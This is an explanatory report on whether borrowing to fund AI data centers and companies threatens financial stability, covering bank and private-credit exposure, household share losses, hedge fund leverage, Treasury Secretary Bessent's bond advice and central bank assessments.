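In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested what would happen to banks if other financial firms borrowed all the money that banks had promised them and those loans became riskier. Capital ratios would fall by more than one percentage point at banks holding about 10 percent of the industry's assets in the United States and about 30 percent in Europe. A fall of that size would make a bank lend less but wouldn't normally make it fail. The test covered all bank lending to these firms, not only lending connected to AI. The Bank for International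 Settlements estimates that loans to AI companies make up nearly 8 percent of large private credit firms' loans. If half of those borrowers defaulted and lenders recovered half of what they were owed, the firms would lose only about 2 percent of their total loans.

The European Central Bank also concluded in November that euro area banks' direct exposure to a fall in AI assets isn't material. It is concerned that banks could lose money indirectly, through their close links with funds and other non-banks.

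### Falling share prices and a halt in construction

In Hepp's scenario, losses on shares are about 100 times losses on loans. By a common rule of thumb, people spend about 3 cents less a year for every dollar their shares lose. If American households lost $10 trillion on shares, they would spend about $300 billion less a year, or 1 percent of the country's output. That is more than twice Hepp's highest estimate of the lenders' losses, and the drop in spending would continue as long as share prices stayed low.

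Savers might find that their other investments fell too. Slok points out that the ten largest companies make up 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, and that AI companies now receive 87 percent of venture capital. Bond funds used to offer savers a way to avoid the technology industry, but they increasingly hold its debt. A retired teacher with an index fund, a bond fund and a stake in BCRED might own three investments that depend on AI without having chosen to bet on it.

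AI construction has supported economic growth, so a halt would reduce that growth. Slok estimates that data center building makes up about 1 percent of American output and will reach about 3 percent at its peak. His figures are lower than the 3.6 percent in the previous section, probably because they include fewer kinds of AI spending.

The damage depends heavily on how fast spending falls. If it fell from 3 percent of output to 1 percent within a year, it would take up to two percentage points off growth, about as much as the whole economy was expected to grow in 2026. If the same fall took four years, it would reduce growth by half a point a year, which the rest of the economy could probably make up. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points that year, a painful slowdown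 but not a global recession.

Falling shares could do more harm if they forced hedge funds, which are lightly regulated and often borrow heavily, to sell other assets. Slok is more concerned about hedge funds' borrowing than about private credit. Many hedge funds use the basis trade, in which they buy Treasury bonds, sell futures contracts on the same bonds and profit from a tiny difference in price. The trade is worthwhile only if a fund borrows many times its own money. Slok says nearly 10 percent of Treasury bonds are in such trades, and 樊 reports that hedge funds' borrowing is the highest since the Federal Reserve's figures began in 2013.

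These funds borrow for short periods, as Bear Stearns did. A fund that lost heavily on AI shares, or whose lenders became nervous, might have to sell its Treasury bonds within days. Something similar happened at the start of the pandemic in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to buy roughly $1 trillion of Treasury bonds in a few weeks to calm the market. If AI set off another crisis of this kind, the underlying cause would be borrowing outside the AI industry.

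AI shares swung wildly in November, and companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week before prices partly recovered, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Hedge funds worsened the swings by cutting their borrowing. The Bank of England found little effect on other markets but warned that a larger shock could make investors sell government bonds.

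### Bessent's advice and the cost of borrowing

AI debt can also affect people without anyone defaulting, if it raises the interest rates that other borrowers pay. Because of this worry, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent advised AI companies in August 2026 to sell fewer long-term bonds, after the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds reached 5.31 percent. He also announced that the Treasury would buy back some of its own long-term bonds, which it could pay for by selling short-term debt.

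He reasoned that the same investors choose between the two kinds of bond. Mallaby and Patterson cite a 40-year Meta bond that yielded well over 7 percent, between 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points more than a 30-year Treasury bond. If enough pension funds and insurers prefer Meta's bond, the government has to offer a higher yield.

Mallaby thought Bessent had it backwards, and that government borrowing was making it more expensive to build data centers. AI debt is small compared with the nearly $32 trillion of Treasury bonds that investors already hold, and the government was running a deficit of almost $2 trillion a year. Stanley Druckenmiller, an investor and Bessent's former mentor, also criticized the plan and said the government should deal with its long-term finances.

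The comparison with $32 trillion is a little unfair to Bessent, because interest rates depend on how much new debt investors have to absorb. AI companies had borrowed more than $680 billion in 2026 by October, about a third of the yearly deficit. That is enough to matter, and Mallaby and Patterson accept that AI debt may be raising yields slightly. But cutting the much larger deficit would do more to lower them.

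Bessent's advice would suit AI companies buying chips better than those constructing buildings, which would have to refinance several times. The Treasury would take the same kind of risk, since it would have to replace its short-term debt sooner, at whatever interest rate investors then demanded.

In a letter to two members of the European Parliament, Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank, wrote that hyperscalers' bonds in euros had no significant effect on government yields and only small, temporary effects on similar corporate bonds. Their main effect, she wrote, was to raise the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs. She expected hyperscalers and other AI companies to borrow much more, however, and said the effect of that was uncertain.

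The Bank of England is somewhat more concerned. It expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Dow Jones. The industry as a whole, including chip makers and data center operators, is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank thinks this "might" be raising real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates around the world. The Federal Reserve puts the AI share much higher, at about 31 percent of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies, probably because it counts more kinds of AI borrower and leaves out bonds sold by banks.

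Other companies are paying more to borrow than they were a year ago, but mostly because government yields have risen. In the Federal Reserve's November report, spreads on American corporate bonds were still below their long-run median, and those on investment-grade bonds had hardly changed since the spring. If AI debt were making lenders wary of companies in general, those spreads would have widened.

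### How worried are the authorities?

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank argues that this financing links firms and markets that used to be separate, so trouble in one is more likely to reach another. Energy prices, government debts and interest rates have also risen, which makes it more likely that several things go wrong at once. A pension fund might cope with a fall in AI shares but struggle if government bonds fell at the same time.

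The risk the Bank described was rising but may still be fairly low. The same report found that Britain's financial system had been resilient and that recent trouble had barely spread between markets. On the same day, the Bank kept its benchmark for major banks' capital at 13 percent and planned to lower some of their minimum requirements, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The Bank would be unlikely to lower those requirements if it expected AI debt to cause a banking crisis soon.

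The Federal Reserve reached a similar judgment about the United States. Its November report called the banking system sound and resilient, and 樊 says it rated the risk of a rush for cash as moderate. The Fed was more concerned about borrowing by hedge funds and life insurers. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that secrecy about AI deals can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides", according to Lichtenberg. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh said in November that its staff had begun to model several futures for AI, including a boom and a disappointment.

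Financial firms seem more nervous than the officials. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 people at banks, funds and other firms which shocks could threaten financial stability in the next 12 to 18 months. EconoTimes reports that 87 percent named AI, up from 50 percent of a similar group in the spring. That is a large increase, even for such a small survey, but they were naming possible dangers, and someone who thought an AI crisis had a 5 percent chance could reasonably have included it.

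The European Central Bank worries more about share prices than about banks. It thinks current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes real demand hard to gauge. It says banks have ample capital and cash to absorb a shock. So the central banks broadly agree with Slok that banks are much safer than in 2008, but they are less confident than he is about the firms that have taken over some of the banks' lending.

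Mallaby asked Slok whether, even if 90 percent of AI lending is sound, the other 10 percent could cause some alarming moments. People in the market had told Mallaby that their own deals were safe but that their rivals were cutting corners. Slok replied that everything depends on how carefully each lender checked its borrowers, and that some data center loans are investment grade and others junk. That is sensible advice for someone choosing a fund, but it doesn't settle how much of the whole market is weak.

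Regulators are still trying to find out who would bear the losses and whether they could spread. In October the Bank of England was running a stress test of Britain's private markets and considering another on AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).
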